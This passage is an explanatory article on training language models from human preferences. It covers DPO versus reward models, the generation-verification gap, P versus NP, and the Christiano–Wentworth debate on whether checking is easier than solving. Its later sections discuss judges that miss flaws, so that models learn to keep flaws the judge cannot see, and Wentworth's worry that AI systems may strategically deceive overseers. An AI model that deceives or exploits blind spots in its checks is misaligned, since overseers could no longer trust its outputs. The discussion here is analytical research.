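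Comparisons determine only the differences between scores. Adding 5 to the score of every answer to a prompt would change none of the predictions. A score of 3 therefore doesn't mean that an answer is good, or that it is better than an answer to a different prompt that scored 2. This does no harm in reinforcement learning with a baseline, because subtracting the baseline removes any constant shared by the scores for a prompt.

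The scores also predict the results of comparisons that nobody made. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, the formula implies that A beats C 88% of the time. This works only if people's preferences fit on a single scale, which is doubtful when the labellers want different things.

### Training on comparisons directly

Developers can also skip the reward model and train the policy on the comparisons themselves. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced the most widely used way of doing this, known as DPO. The derivation, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out step by step, begins with the same goal as reinforcement learning with a drift penalty: a high average grade, minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference model. If the policy can take any form, the best one has an exact formula:

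$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The best policy takes the reference model's probability for each answer and multiplies it by a factor that grows with the grade. With $\beta = 0.1$, a grade that is 0.1 higher makes the factor 2.7 times larger. The number $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Nobody can compute it in practice, because it is a sum over every possible answer to the prompt. But the formula can be solved for the grade:

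$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Every policy therefore implies a score for every answer, which measures how much more likely the policy makes that answer than the reference model did. The term with $Z(x)$ is the same for all answers to a prompt. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only differences between scores, so the term cancels, and what remains is a loss that contains no reward model:

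$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

Training on this loss makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. With $\beta = 0.1$, the two logarithms have to differ by 10 before the policy's implied scores give the preferred answer a 73% chance of winning. A difference of 10 is a factor of about 22,000, but it builds up over many tokens. If both summaries are 50 tokens long, the policy can reach it by making each token of the preferred summary about 10% more likely and each token of the rejected one about 10% less likely.

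DPO is much simpler to run than reinforcement learning. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) notes that it takes less memory and that the model does not need to write answers during training. The original DPO paper reported results as good as those of standard reinforcement learning, or better, with almost no tuning. The paper left open how well DPO would do on unfamiliar inputs compared with an explicit reward model.

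Researchers call training on a fixed collection of answers *offline*, and training on answers the model writes as it learns *online*. Plain DPO is offline. Reinforcement learning against a reward model is online, although the reward model may have been trained on the same human comparisons that DPO uses.

### Why the reward model should not help

In most careful comparisons, taking the longer route of training a reward model first gives better results. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) ask why it helps, given that there are good reasons to expect no benefit.

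One reason comes from information theory. A reward model's only information about people's preferences comes from the comparisons in its training data. No person judges the new summaries it grades, so its grades add no information about what people want. By the data processing inequality, a basic theorem, processing data can lose information about its source but cannot add any. DPO trains on the same comparisons and usually starts from the same language model.

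The other reason is a theorem by Swamy and colleagues. If the reward model and the policy can express exactly the same set of scoring functions, and training always finds the best solution, then the two routes lead to the same policies, regardless of how many comparisons there are or which answers they cover.

The proof is short without a reference model. A policy's score for an answer is the logarithm of the answer's probability, $\log \pi(y \mid x)$. Fitting these scores to the comparisons is then the same problem as fitting a reward model to them, so the best reward model is $r = \log \pi$, where $\pi$ is the best-fitting policy. Reinforcement learning against a score $r$, with a bonus for keeping answers varied, leads to a policy proportional to $e^{r}$. Since $e^{\log \pi} = \pi$, this is the policy that direct training would have found. The theorem also holds with a reference model,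 provided the policy network can represent the best solution.

### The summarisation experiment

Swamy and colleagues then designed an experiment to match the theorem's assumptions as closely as they could. They used the Reddit summaries that Stiennon and colleagues had collected and Pythia, a family of small open language models. They fine-tuned each model on about 117,000 target summaries. They trained one copy of each fine-tuned model with offline DPO on about 93,000 human comparisons, and another copy, with one extra layer, as a reward model on the same comparisons.

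For the online runs, the policy generated 25 summaries of each post and the reward model ranked them. The researchers paired the best summary with the worst and trained the policy on these new pairs with the DPO loss. They used the same loss in every run so that the offline and online methods differed only in their data. The policy generated all its summaries in one batch before training, whereas full reinforcement learning would keep generating new ones during training.

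GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then compared each policy's summaries with ones written by people. The win rates in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, in percent and averaged over three runs, were:

| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 26.2 | 30.5 |
| Offline DPO | 49.7 | 54.9 |
| Offline DPO, two passes | 52.2 | not reported |
| Online DPO from the fine-tuned model | 56.1 | 60.8 |
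| Online DPO from the offline DPO model | 59.3 | 59.4 |

At both sizes, online training from the fine-tuned model beat offline DPO by about six points with the same number of training steps. After one pass of offline DPO over the comparisons, online training raised the smaller model from 49.7% to 59.3%, while a second pass over the same comparisons raised it only to 52.2%. Training with the reward model therefore used information in the human data that direct training had missed.

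The researchers scored each policy on 600 posts, so a single win rate has a standard error of about two points. The six-point gaps are larger than that, but the difference between the two online runs at 2.8 billion parameters could be chance. In the 2025 version of the paper, the researchers also measured how well the policies fitted the human comparisons, with a penalty for drift, to check that online training had not just exploited quirks in GPT-4o's judgments. Online training improved this measure too.

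### Explanations that fell short

Swamy and colleagues considered five other explanations, some from earlier work and some their own, before settling on the one they favour. They do not claim to have ruled out all five.

**Answers that the model writes itself are more useful.** Such answers reduced forgetting in experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues. Swamy and colleagues object that this doesn't explain the benefit, because a reward model trained on the old answers grades the new ones. In principle, one could calculate the best policy for a reward model without writing any new answers.

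**Offline training drifts too far from the reference model.** The comparisons cover only some of the answers a policy might write, so offline DPO has little control over the rest. Swamy and colleagues accept that this contributes to the gap. But other researchers added an explicit drift penalty to DPO and did not close the gap. Some offline methods also do well without a reference model, and the offline and online runs in the summarisation experiment used the same form of penalty.

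Offline training does not seem to do worse than online training because it is a harder search problem. Extra examples can make a solution easier to find even when they add no information, just as filling in more squares makes a Sudoku easier. If search difficulty were the reason, more machine-graded pairs should help. But when the researchers nearly tripled the number of posts for online training, the win rate rose only from 56.1% to 56.6% for the smaller model and from 60.8% to 61.2% for the larger one.

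**Reward models make better use of varied data.** The human comparisons covered summaries from many models. The researchers replaced them with a narrower set, in which the fine-tuned model wrote both summaries and GPT-4o chose the better one. Online training still raised the DPO model's win rate from 56.8% to 65.2%.

**Reward models generalise better to unfamiliar answers.** When Swamy and colleagues used different judges to pick the best of up to 25 summaries, the separate reward model picked better ones than a DPO policy's implied scores did. It was also better on familiar data. On human comparisons held back from training, the 1.4-billion-parameter reward model had a likelihood of 0.593, compared with 0.526 for the DPO policy's implied scores and 0.567 for a policy trained without the reference model. Guessing would give 0.5. It was still unexplained why the same network, trained on the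 same data, judged better when it wasn't also a policy.

### A simple judge narrows the search

Swamy and colleagues favour the explanation that judging summaries is simpler than writing them. They illustrate this with a maze. A judge can recognise a good route by checking that it reaches the exit without passing through a wall, but a policy has to learn which way to turn at every point and needs examples that cover all of those points. Researchers call this difference a *generation-verification gap*, and computer scientists believe that many problems have one.

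This alone doesn't resolve the problem raised by the theorem. The reward model and the policy are networks of the same size, so in principle there are as many possible judges as policies. Swamy and colleagues reply that neural networks tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples, even when the networks are large enough to represent complicated ones. Researchers disagree about why, but the tendency is well documented. A limited number of comparisons may therefore be enough to learn a good judge but not to learn a good policy directly.

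Reinforcement learning then finds the best policy for that judge. The policy may be complicated, but finding it takes computing power rather than more human judgements. This two-stage training only has to choose among policies that are best for some simple judge, whereas offline DPO has to choose among all policies with the same amount of data. Swamy and colleagues prove that offline training would give the same result if it could be limited to the smaller set, but they know of no way to limit it except by training a simple judge first.

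The policy is the more complicated of the two because it has to plan ahead. A reward model sees the finished summary. A policy chooses one token at a time, and the value of each choice depends on everything that could follow. Leaving out the reference model, the value of adding token $a$ to an unfinished answer $s$ is

$$Q(s,a) = \log \sum_{y \text{ beginning with } s,a} e^{r(y)}$$

where the sum runs over every possible way of finishing the answer. For the post about the first date, a judge can check whether the finished summary mentions that the date is the poster's first. A policy choosing its third word has to allow for all the ways in which the summary could still mention it before running out of space. DPO tries to learn $Q$ from the comparisons directly. The two-stage route learns only $r$ from them.

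*Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) takes a similar approach with target answers. It assumes that the rule for what counts as a good answer belongs to a known set of possible rules, but makes no such assumption about the demonstrator.

### Making judging as hard as writing

If this explanation is right, online training should stop helping when judging is no easier than writing. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways with the 1.4-billion-parameter model.

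The first experiment made writing easier by asking for two-word summaries, which require almost no planning. GPT-4o wrote the training pairs and chose the winners, because no human comparisons existed for this task. Fine-tuning alone gave a win rate of 6.3%, offline DPO 21.9% and online DPO 23.2%. The gain from online over offline DPO was 1.3 points, compared with 9.6 for full-length summaries.

They then made judging harder by replacing people's preferences with ROUGE-L, a score that measures how many words a summary shares, in the same order, with a reference summary. The policy and the reward model never saw the references. To predict the score exactly, a judge would have to know the reference summary for every post, and a judge that knew it could copy it out. Offline DPO reached 0.354, and online training left it at 0.352. A second pass of offline DPO reached 0.358, so some improvement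 was still possible.

Both results fit the prediction, but each could have another cause. A set of 25 two-word summaries probably contains many near-duplicates, which leaves the reward model little to choose from. In the ROUGE-L test, the reward model may have learned very little about the hidden references, and a poor judge would not help under any of the explanations.

To test directly whether summaries are easy to judge, the researchers also had reward models of 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters pick the best of up to 25 summaries. Larger reward models did not pick noticeably better summaries, even when a 6.9-billion-parameter policy had written them, but larger policies did write better ones. A small network therefore seems to be enough for judging summaries but not for writing them.

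This does not hold for every task. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) trained language models to judge answers, then used them to train a 1.7-billion-parameter policy on problems whose answers are mathematical objects. Training improved the judging accuracy of a 32-billion-parameter model by 10%. It barely improved a judge the same size as the policy, and the policy did not improve when trained with that judge.

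### Later support and dissent

The main experiment covers one task, with short answers and models of at most 2.8 billion parameters. Swamy and colleagues used another language model to measure the results. They expect the advantage of online training to grow on tasks that need more planning, such as long conversations or work with software tools, but they did not test this. They also expect the advantage to disappear with unlimited comparisons. In the 2025 version, they trained on smaller and smaller fractions of the data and found a steady gap of 10 to 12 points, which fits their explanation but doesn't show how much data would close the gap.

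Shi and colleagues support the argument about data with a mathematical example. A policy writes two tokens, and the grade for the first depends on only $k$ of its $d$ features. A reward model can exploit this, so its error shrinks roughly as $k\log d/n$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons. A DPO policy must also learn how the first token affects the second, which depends on all $d$ features, so its error shrinks only as $d/n$. If 50 of 1,000 features matter, the reward model needs about a third as many comparisons as DPO, ignoring constants. Reaching the reward model's rate requires an impractical search for the relevant features, and the guarantee for a practical method is weaker. In an experiment with a 774-million-parameter model and 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, separate reward models learned more from small datasets.

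They also show that the two-stage route does not always win. Even with unlimited comparisons, the result depends on which network is too limited for its job:

- If the policy network is too limited but the reward model is accurate, the two-stage route does at least as well as DPO and sometimes better.
- If the reward model is too limited but the policy is not, DPO does at least as well and sometimes better.
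- If both are too limited, either can win.

Shi and colleagues confirmed the first two cases by freezing parts of the networks during training. They suggest that DPO did so well in the original DPO paper partly because the paper compared it with reinforcement learning that used a weak reward model.

*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an example with three possible answers in which DPO makes the policy worse, even with unlimited comparisons and perfect optimisation. The policy cannot represent the ideal solution, so DPO finds a compromise that depends on how often people compared each pair of answers. Reinforcement learning with an accurate reward model would have improved the same policy. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) likewise proves that the two methods optimise different objectives when an assumption behind their equivalence fails. More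 data will therefore close the gap between DPO and RLHF only if the policy network is flexible enough.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) most directly challenge the idea that a policy must learn to write good answers in order to judge them. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, they studied why the scores implied by a DPO policy rank answers less accurately than a separate reward model does. If the idea were right, the policy should be a poor judge on tasks where good answers are hard to write. They tested this on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. These are easy to check but can be very hard to find. A 1-billion-parameter model trained with the DPO loss could not produce a single correct route, but it told correct routes from incorrect ones 99.3% of the time, slightly better than the separate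 reward model's 98.0%.

Their theory shows how this is possible. To score correct answers higher than incorrect ones by a margin $\delta$, a policy needs to raise their total probability by a factor of at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$. With a margin of 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, that factor is about 22,000. A policy that originally found a correct answer once in $10^{20}$ attempts would still need about $5 \times 10^{15}$ attempts.

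Razin and colleagues blame the policy's dependence on exact wording. Making one phrase more likely takes probability away from other phrases, including those with the same meaning. In one test, they trained several small models to prefer answers that agreed with a statement over answers that disagreed. The separate reward models and the policies' implied scores were both perfect on the original wording. On paraphrases, the reward models were still perfect, but the policies' implied scores favored the right answer only about 2% of the time.

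More realistic data gave a less one-sided result. After training on general chat, the separate reward models ranked 75.2% of similar pairs correctly, compared with 64.6% for the implied scores. When the researchers paraphrased or translated the answers, the figures fell to 66.5% and 60.2%. But on maths and code, the implied scores did better, at 72.0% against 62.1%.

Razin and colleagues accept that a generation-verification gap may still help to explain why two-stage training produces better policies, but they dispute that it explains why separate reward models are better at ranking. Swamy and colleagues had counted this ranking advantage among the results their explanation predicted, so the advantage is now weaker evidence for that explanation. Dependence on wording might also explain the ROUGE-L result, because a judge that relies on exact words loses little when the score depends on them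 too. The summarisation experiments do not distinguish between the two explanations.

Researchers agree more widely that fresh answers help. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) reviews studies in which researchers repeatedly collected new pairs from the updated model and trained on them with DPO, which worked much better than plain offline DPO. Developers can also use both routes in turn. *Thomson* (2026) describes a model trained with two rounds of DPO to prepare it for reinforcement learning. The developers checked the best grade among several attempts at each task as well as the average, because later training can reinforce a good answer only if the model sometimes writes one. DPO improved the best grade at every number of attempts they tried.

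## Why checking can be easier than solving, and when it is not

Swamy and colleagues attribute the benefit of a reward model to a gap between judging a summary and writing one. In computer science, the idea that checking is easier than solving has an exact meaning, which underlies the unsolved P versus NP question. The exact version covers far fewer tasks than the everyday version, and researchers who disagree about what judges can teach sometimes have different versions in mind.

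### Short certificates

The Clay Mathematics Institute's *The P versus NP Problem*, a short introduction for the public, uses the number 13,717,421 as an example. Someone told that it is the product of two smaller numbers might not know whether to believe it, but if told that the numbers are 3607 and 3803, they can check with one multiplication on a calculator. Finding the factors from scratch takes longer. The simplest method is to divide by 2, 3, 5 and each later prime until one fits exactly, which takes 504 divisions because 3607 is the 504th prime.

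The difference grows fast as the numbers get larger. A computer can multiply two 100-digit primes in far less than a second, since the school method needs only about 10,000 single-digit multiplications. Recovering the primes by dividing their product by every smaller prime would take at least $10^{96}$ divisions. Faster methods exist, but nobody has published one for ordinary computers whose running time stays manageable as the numbers grow.

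Cook (2022), who first posed the P versus NP question in 1971, gives the formal definitions in the institute's official problem statement, also titled *The P versus NP Problem*. A *decision problem* has a yes-or-no answer. One example is whether a number $b$ has a divisor that is greater than 1 and less than $a$. If the answer is yes, any such divisor proves it, and Cook calls a proof of this kind a *certificate*. The class *NP* consists of the decision problems in which every yes has a short certificate that a program can check quickly. In symbols, a problem is in NP if there is a fixed number $k$ and a quick check $R$ such that, for every question $w$:

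$$w \in L \iff \text{some } y \text{ satisfies } |y| \le |w|^k \text{ and } R(w,y)$$

Here $L$ is the set of questions whose answer is yes, $y$ is the certificate, and $|w|$ and $|y|$ are lengths in symbols. "Quick" means in *polynomial time*, where the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length, such as its square or cube. *P* is the class of decision problems that a program can solve in polynomial time without a certificate.

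Every problem in P is also in NP, because a checker that can solve the problem itself doesn't need the certificate. The P versus NP question is whether every problem in NP is also in P. Limiting problems to yes-or-no answers loses little, because a series of such answers can locate a solution. For example, a program that could tell whether a number has a divisor below a given limit could find the smallest factor of 13,717,421 in about 24 questions, by halving the range each time.

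The definition requires a certificate only for a yes answer. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Given 300 names, a program can check all 44,850 pairs almost instantly. But no list of names can prove that no such group exists. Complexity theorists suspect that for many problems like this one, a no answer has no short certificate of any kind.

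### What P ≠ NP would mean for everyday tasks

Most complexity theorists believe that P ≠ NP. If they are right, some problems have answers that can be checked quickly, but no program can solve every case of them in polynomial time. The question was still open on 3 December 2026, according to *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's column on maths and AI. Anthropic and OpenAI had recently announced proofs of an algebraic counterpart, VP ≠ VNP, but it is not known whether those proofs will help with P versus NP.

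A proof that P ≠ NP would not settle how hard everyday tasks are, because it would concern the hardest cases of a problem as the inputs grow without limit. Cook points out that even if P ≠ NP, a fast method might still work on most inputs. Fortnow expects that existing programs and neural networks could do fine on the cases people care about. P = NP might not help in practice either, because polynomial time can be very long. A program that takes $n^{100}$ steps needs $10^{100}$ steps for an input of ten symbols.

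P ≠ NP does not apply to tasks whose solutions cannot be checked quickly. Cook considers what people could do with a fast solver for every problem in NP. They could find a proof of any theorem that has a reasonably short one, because a program can check formal proofs quickly. To design aeroplane wings or compose music with the solver, they would first need a program that could judge whether a wing or a piece of music is good.

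Training on grades doesn't depend on whether P equals NP. It needs a judge that is usually right about the answers a particular model writes. Razin and colleagues' small model recognised correct routes through a network almost perfectly but never produced one, which shows that a given model can be better at checking answers than at producing them.

### Comparing the work

Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, compares solving and checking for several tasks. A sudoku may take many attempts to solve, but checking a finished grid only requires looking at each row, column and box. A team of engineers needs years to build a site like Instagram, but anyone can quickly see whether it works. Answering the questions in BrowseComp, a test of web research, may require searching hundreds of sites, while a proposed answer is often easy to check.

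For other tasks, checking takes about as much work as solving. A person checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers has to do much the same addition again. Reading someone else's data-processing program closely enough to be sure it is right can take as long as writing a new one.

Checking can also take far longer than solving. Fact-checking every statement in an essay may take more time than writing the essay. Testing a diet of only bison and broccoli takes years, even though someone can propose it in seconds.

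The essay and the diet are quick to produce because they are only untested proposals. Writing an essay in which every statement is true, or finding a diet that improves health, would take a great deal of research. But a model in training produces many untested proposals at a time, and each one needs a grade. For diets, judging would be the slow part of training, and a judge that could not wait years for results could only grade how convincing a proposal sounds.

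The Instagram example depends on what it means for a site to work. A visitor can see that the photos load, but not whether the site stores passwords safely.

### Doing the work in advance

Preparation can make checking much easier. Wei's examples are an answer key for a competition maths problem and a set of test cases for a program. If the task is to name a Dutch footballer, a list of famous ones would help, although somebody would still have to look up any name not on it.

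Preparation is worthwhile because the judge can reuse it. Suppose an expert needs an hour to solve a problem, and just as long to check an answer without a key. Grading a thousand attempts that way would take a thousand hours. If the expert instead spends an hour preparing a key, a computer can use it to grade all the attempts in a moment.

A person can sometimes prepare a problem and its answer without solving the problem. For example, they can multiply two known primes and ask the model to factor the product. They know the answer because they started from it, even if they don't know how to factor large numbers.

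A prepared check covers only what people put into it. If the largest number comes last in every test case, a program meant to find the largest number in a list can pass by always returning the last one. Proof checkers leave much less room for error, but someone must first translate the theorem into the checker's language. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, warns that if the translation is wrong, the checker Lean may confirm a different theorem from the intended one. He also considers Lean's record good and expects people to get better at translating.

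### Verifier's law

Wei's *verifier's law* is that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how easy the answers are to verify. He adds that AI will solve every task that is both possible to solve and easy to verify. He lists five conditions that make a task suitable:

- Everyone agrees on what a good answer is.
- A judge can check an answer within seconds.
- Many answers can go through the check at the same time.
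- The verdict follows the true quality of the answer closely.
- The judge can rank many answers to the same problem by quality.

Wei's evidence is the observation that nearly all the popular AI benchmarks of the previous ten years met every condition except the ranking one, and that AI had solved most proposed benchmarks. Wei measures neither ease of training nor ease of verification, so the claim that they are proportional is a conjecture. The claim that AI will solve all such tasks is a prediction.

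The observation is also weaker evidence than it seems. Wei himself notes that hard-to-score benchmarks are less likely to become popular. The historical record therefore contains few tasks that are hard to check, which makes it difficult to tell how much ease of checking contributed to the progress.

For benchmarks that only mark answers right or wrong, Wei suggests averaging the marks over many examples to meet the ranking condition. The average measures a model's progress smoothly, but it doesn't rank the answers to any one problem, so the model still learns nothing from a problem it always fails.

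AlphaEvolve, a Google system that Wei describes as a clever form of guess-and-check, works on tasks that meet all five conditions. One was to find the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven hexagons with sides of length 1. A program can check that the small hexagons fit without overlapping, and the size of the outer one serves as the grade, so even a tiny reduction improves the grade. Wei expected AI to solve every solvable problem of this kind within a few years.

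Results in mathematics have since given the prediction some support. According to Quanta Magazine, the AI proofs of VP ≠ VNP settled a conjecture from 1979, and both came with versions for Lean. P versus NP is a harder test. A computer could quickly check a formal proof that resolved it, but Fortnow does not expect to see one in his lifetime, from a person or a machine. A reader of his post replied that AI may soon do the equivalent of centuries of mathematical research in months or days. If AI failed to resolve P versus NP, that would not refute Wei's prediction, because nobody knows whether a proof exists. The same is true of any unsolved problem that might be impossible.

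### Programs that stop and piles of sand

Wei's examples don't settle whether checking is generally easier than solving. Two AI safety researchers, Paul Christiano and John Wentworth, have argued about this at length. Christiano, who helped develop training from human feedback, starts with everyday examples. Reviewing a paper is easier than writing one, investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into it, and people can tell that software is useful to them without being able to write it.

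Wentworth objects to using P versus NP to support this rule. Problems in NP are by definition those whose solutions can be checked quickly, so P ≠ NP would show only that checking is easier than solving when checking is easy. His counterexample is writing a program that halts, or eventually stops. It is easy to write one that prints a word and ends, but Alan Turing proved that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether it halts.

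The example gives the writer an easier job than the judge. The writer can choose one simple program, while the judge has to handle any program submitted. If the program halts, the writer can also help the judge by stating how many steps it takes, and the judge can then run it for that long to check. The number works as a certificate, but it may be enormously long, which NP does not allow.

Christiano replies that a judge doesn't have to decide every case. Suppose the task is to make a pile of sand more than six inches tall. A worker can easily make a twelve-inch pile, so if the worker brings one that is 6.000001 inches tall, the judge can ask for a taller one instead of measuring it precisely. Similarly, a judge can send back any program that does not obviously halt.

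In training, if the judge fails every program it cannot follow, programs that obviously halt get positive advantages and become more likely. The halting problem therefore doesn't prevent a judge from teaching a model to write programs that halt. But the judge also fails some correct answers, so the model learns to keep to programs the judge can check.

Sending answers back helps only when the judge detects its own uncertainty. If it misses a mistake and rates the answer correct with high confidence, it will accept the answer.

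### Flaws that buyers do not look for

Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, argues that such oversights are normal. He says that if he researched a random object in his house, such as the keyboard or the fridge, he would usually find flaws that made his life worse and that he would have paid to avoid. He didn't know to look for these flaws when he bought it, so the maker had no incentive to remove them. He mentions getting a sore neck at his desk and taking some time to work out that the screen's position was causing it.

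One commenter answered that Wentworth was arguing against the claim that checking is easy, whereas the claim in dispute is that checking is *easier than making*. Hidden flaws in a fridge would count against that claim only if it were easier to build a better fridge from scratch than to notice the flaws. Another commenter pointed out that he can tell whether a bottle is watertight without knowing how to make one.

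A judge who could never build a fridge can still choose the better of two, and this ability is enough for the judge's grades to teach a model to do something the judge cannot. But if two answers differ only in a flaw that the judge never notices, they get the same grade, so training does not teach the model to avoid that flaw.

In the comments, Wentworth adds that most real problems are not in NP. For example, he could not write a program to test whether a fridge is the best one for him by his own long-term values. Another commenter replied that this difficulty has little to do with computing. Counting the solutions of a large logical formula seems to take an enormous number of steps, but a program that does it is easy to write. Nobody can describe even a slow program for choosing the right fridge, so a faster computer would not help. P versus NP is relevant only to problems like the formula,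 where the difficulty is the number of steps.

In other examples from Wentworth, the person checking lacks information. A reader of a medical paper can look for signs of invented data, but often cannot tell from the paper alone whether its result is true. If a hundred people each build one part of a product and it fails, a worker may never find out whether their part caused the failure. This is the credit assignment problem again, and sampling many attempts cannot solve it for an expensive project that happens only once.

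### When somebody tries to fool the judge

Wentworth thinks his halting example matters most when there is an adversary. He considers checking that software is secure harder than writing secure software, because the checker has to allow for every input an attacker might choose. He also argues that reviewing papers is easier than writing them only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every problem. If missing one carried a death sentence, he says, almost nobody would feel competent to review. Christiano answers that if including an error carried the same penalty, nobody would feel competent to write a paper either.

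Christiano argues that the difficulty arises because an attacker can hide a flaw in one place, while the defender has to search everywhere. Once somebody points to the flaw, confirming it is usually easy, in his view. He looked at some results from a contest for harmful programs that look innocent, and found that lay people could recognise the trick fairly quickly when told where it was. Jan Leike likewise argues in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that people are poor at finding bugs but find it much easier to judge whether a suspected bug is real. Developers rely on this when they train a second model to criticise answers for the judge.

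Christiano asked for an example of a security flaw that is hard to confirm even after somebody points it out. Wentworth replied that people would mostly fail to notice such examples if they existed, so never having seen one is only weak evidence that they are rare. He also cited juries, which reach unreliable verdicts even though each side's lawyers point out the other's mistakes. A commenter objected that juries may go wrong for other reasons.

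Christiano answered that people can measure the difficulty. In fields where the correct answer eventually becomes known, they can look for flaws that take an hour to confirm, then ten, then a hundred. If a claim about a security hole is too complicated to follow, the person who makes it can prove it by breaking into the system.

Wentworth's reasoning is sound when a judge's verdicts are the only evidence of its accuracy. Christiano's proposal provides other evidence by having developers plant known errors in answers and count how many the judge misses, with and without a hint. This test covers only errors that somebody thought to plant, so it gives a lower limit on what the judge can miss.

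### Confirming one flaw and ruling out all flaws

Several commenters noted that "verification" can mean confirming that a flaw exists, which takes one example, or confirming that there are none, which requires covering every possible case.

Suppose a Java program finds the midpoint of two whole numbers by adding them and halving the sum. It works for small numbers. If both numbers are two billion, it returns −147,483,648, because the sum doesn't fit into the 32 bits that Java normally uses for a whole number. Anyone can confirm the fault by running that one case. A tester who didn't know about it would need almost 600 years to try every pair, even at a billion pairs a second.

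The pair of numbers is a short certificate that the program has a fault. A program without faults may not have a short certificate of that fact, but where one exists, a judge can insist on seeing it. Cook notes, for example, that the complete list of a number's prime factors proves that it has no divisor in a given range. Programmers can likewise supply a formal proof that their code is correct, but the proof needs an exact statement of what the code should do. Wentworth finds that writing this statement takes at least as much work as writing the code, if he understands what he wants well enough to state it at all.

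Another commenter applied this to a judge helped by an AI system. The system points out a fault, a programmer repairs it, and they repeat. The program improves each time, but when the system stops finding faults, nobody knows whether any remain.

A judge can still raise average quality while missing most flaws. Suppose it passes every sound answer and catches a certain kind of flaw 30% of the time. Sound answers get an average grade of 1 and flawed ones 0.7, so over many groups of answers, training makes the flaw less common. Suppose instead that the judge always catches three of ten kinds of flaw and never catches the other seven. Answers with only those seven kinds get full marks, so further training against that judge won't remove those flaws.

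Checking that a system lacks one dangerous fault is much harder. Wentworth is mainly concerned with this case. He asks whether people could safely hand over AI safety research to AI systems, and argues that a single essential property that is hard to check, such as whether a system strategically deceives people, would be enough to prevent it. A commenter replied that people can detect some forms of deception, and that finding them would at least show developers that their training process was producing deceptive systems. That could be a reason to change the process, but passing every test would not show that a system was honest.

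### Whether judging is easier to learn

Beren Millidge, another AI researcher, argues that neural networks learn to judge outcomes more easily than they learn to bring them about, and that their judgement should carry over better to new situations. If so, developers could train a useful judge with less data than they would need to teach the task directly.

Millidge's first piece of evidence is that a reward model is often a language model with a small extra layer, and that developers get good results from it with little effort. This evidence supports his claim about learning, since it suggests that pretraining already provides most of what the judge needs. It doesn't show that judging takes little computation, because the extra layer is small only because it works on the output of the entire language model, which still has to run.

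Millidge also points out that people write about their values all the time, so pretraining data contains plenty of examples. Acting effectively over a long period in an unpredictable world is harder to learn from text. He sees the same order in human development, where young children know what they want well before they can get it. But judging can also require predicting long-term effects, and a child who knows it likes a meal can't tell whether the diet will be good for it in ten years.

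His argument about uncertainty resembles Christiano's. An unsure judge can assume an answer is bad, usually with little harm, while a model that has to act must sometimes try things whose results it cannot predict. Like sending back unclear answers, this caution does not help when the judge is confident but wrong.

The experiments so far suggest that whether checking is easier than solving depends on the task. A small reward model was enough for judging summaries, but a small judge learned little about answers that were mathematical objects. A judge without an answer key may have to work through much of the mathematics itself, as with the 900-digit sum. Millidge also accepts that a policy trained directly against a reward model may find answers that the reward model scores too highly, especially when the policy is the more powerful network.

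## How selection by a judge carries a model past its teachers

A judge can recognise a good answer only after the model has written one, so training on grades repeats three steps. The model writes several different answers to the same prompt, the judge selects the better ones, and the update makes those and similar answers more frequent. The next batch is then better on average. Horse breeders similarly get faster horses by timing the ones they have and breeding from the winners, without knowing how to design a faster horse.

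The model's answers vary because it picks each token at random, according to the probabilities it assigns. If it always took the most probable token, it would write the same answer every time, and the judge would have nothing to choose from. For training to improve the model, it has to write a good answer at least occasionally, and the judge has to rank good answers above bad ones more often than the reverse, but neither the judge nor the model's teachers have to be able to write a good answer themselves.

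### The arithmetic of selection

Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem 2% of the time, and the judge accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, 20 are right and 980 are wrong. The judge accepts 18 of the right ones and 98 of the wrong ones. Most of the accepted answers are wrong, but 18 out of 116 is 15.5%, nearly eight times the share the model started with. If training makes the model write answers in the same proportions as the accepted ones, it will be right 15.5% of the time. A second round raises the share to 62% and a third to 94%.

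The pattern is easier to see in odds. Let $p$ be the share of right answers before a round and $p'$ the share after it. If the judge accepts right answers with probability $a$ and wrong ones with probability $b$, then

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{a}{b}\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Here $a/b$ is 9. The odds of a right answer start at 1 to 49 and rise to 9 to 49, then 81 to 49, then 729 to 49.

Only the ratio of the two acceptance rates matters. A judge that accepts 55% of right answers and 45% of wrong ones multiplies the odds of a right answer by about 1.2 each round, so the model takes 20 rounds to go from 2% right answers to more than half. If the two rates are equal, training does not improve the model, and if the judge accepts wrong answers more often, training makes it worse. The formula does not include how often the judge could solve the problem itself.

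A real update moves the model only a small part of the way towards the accepted answers, so each round in this example stands for many training steps.

### Fresh mistakes and repeated ones

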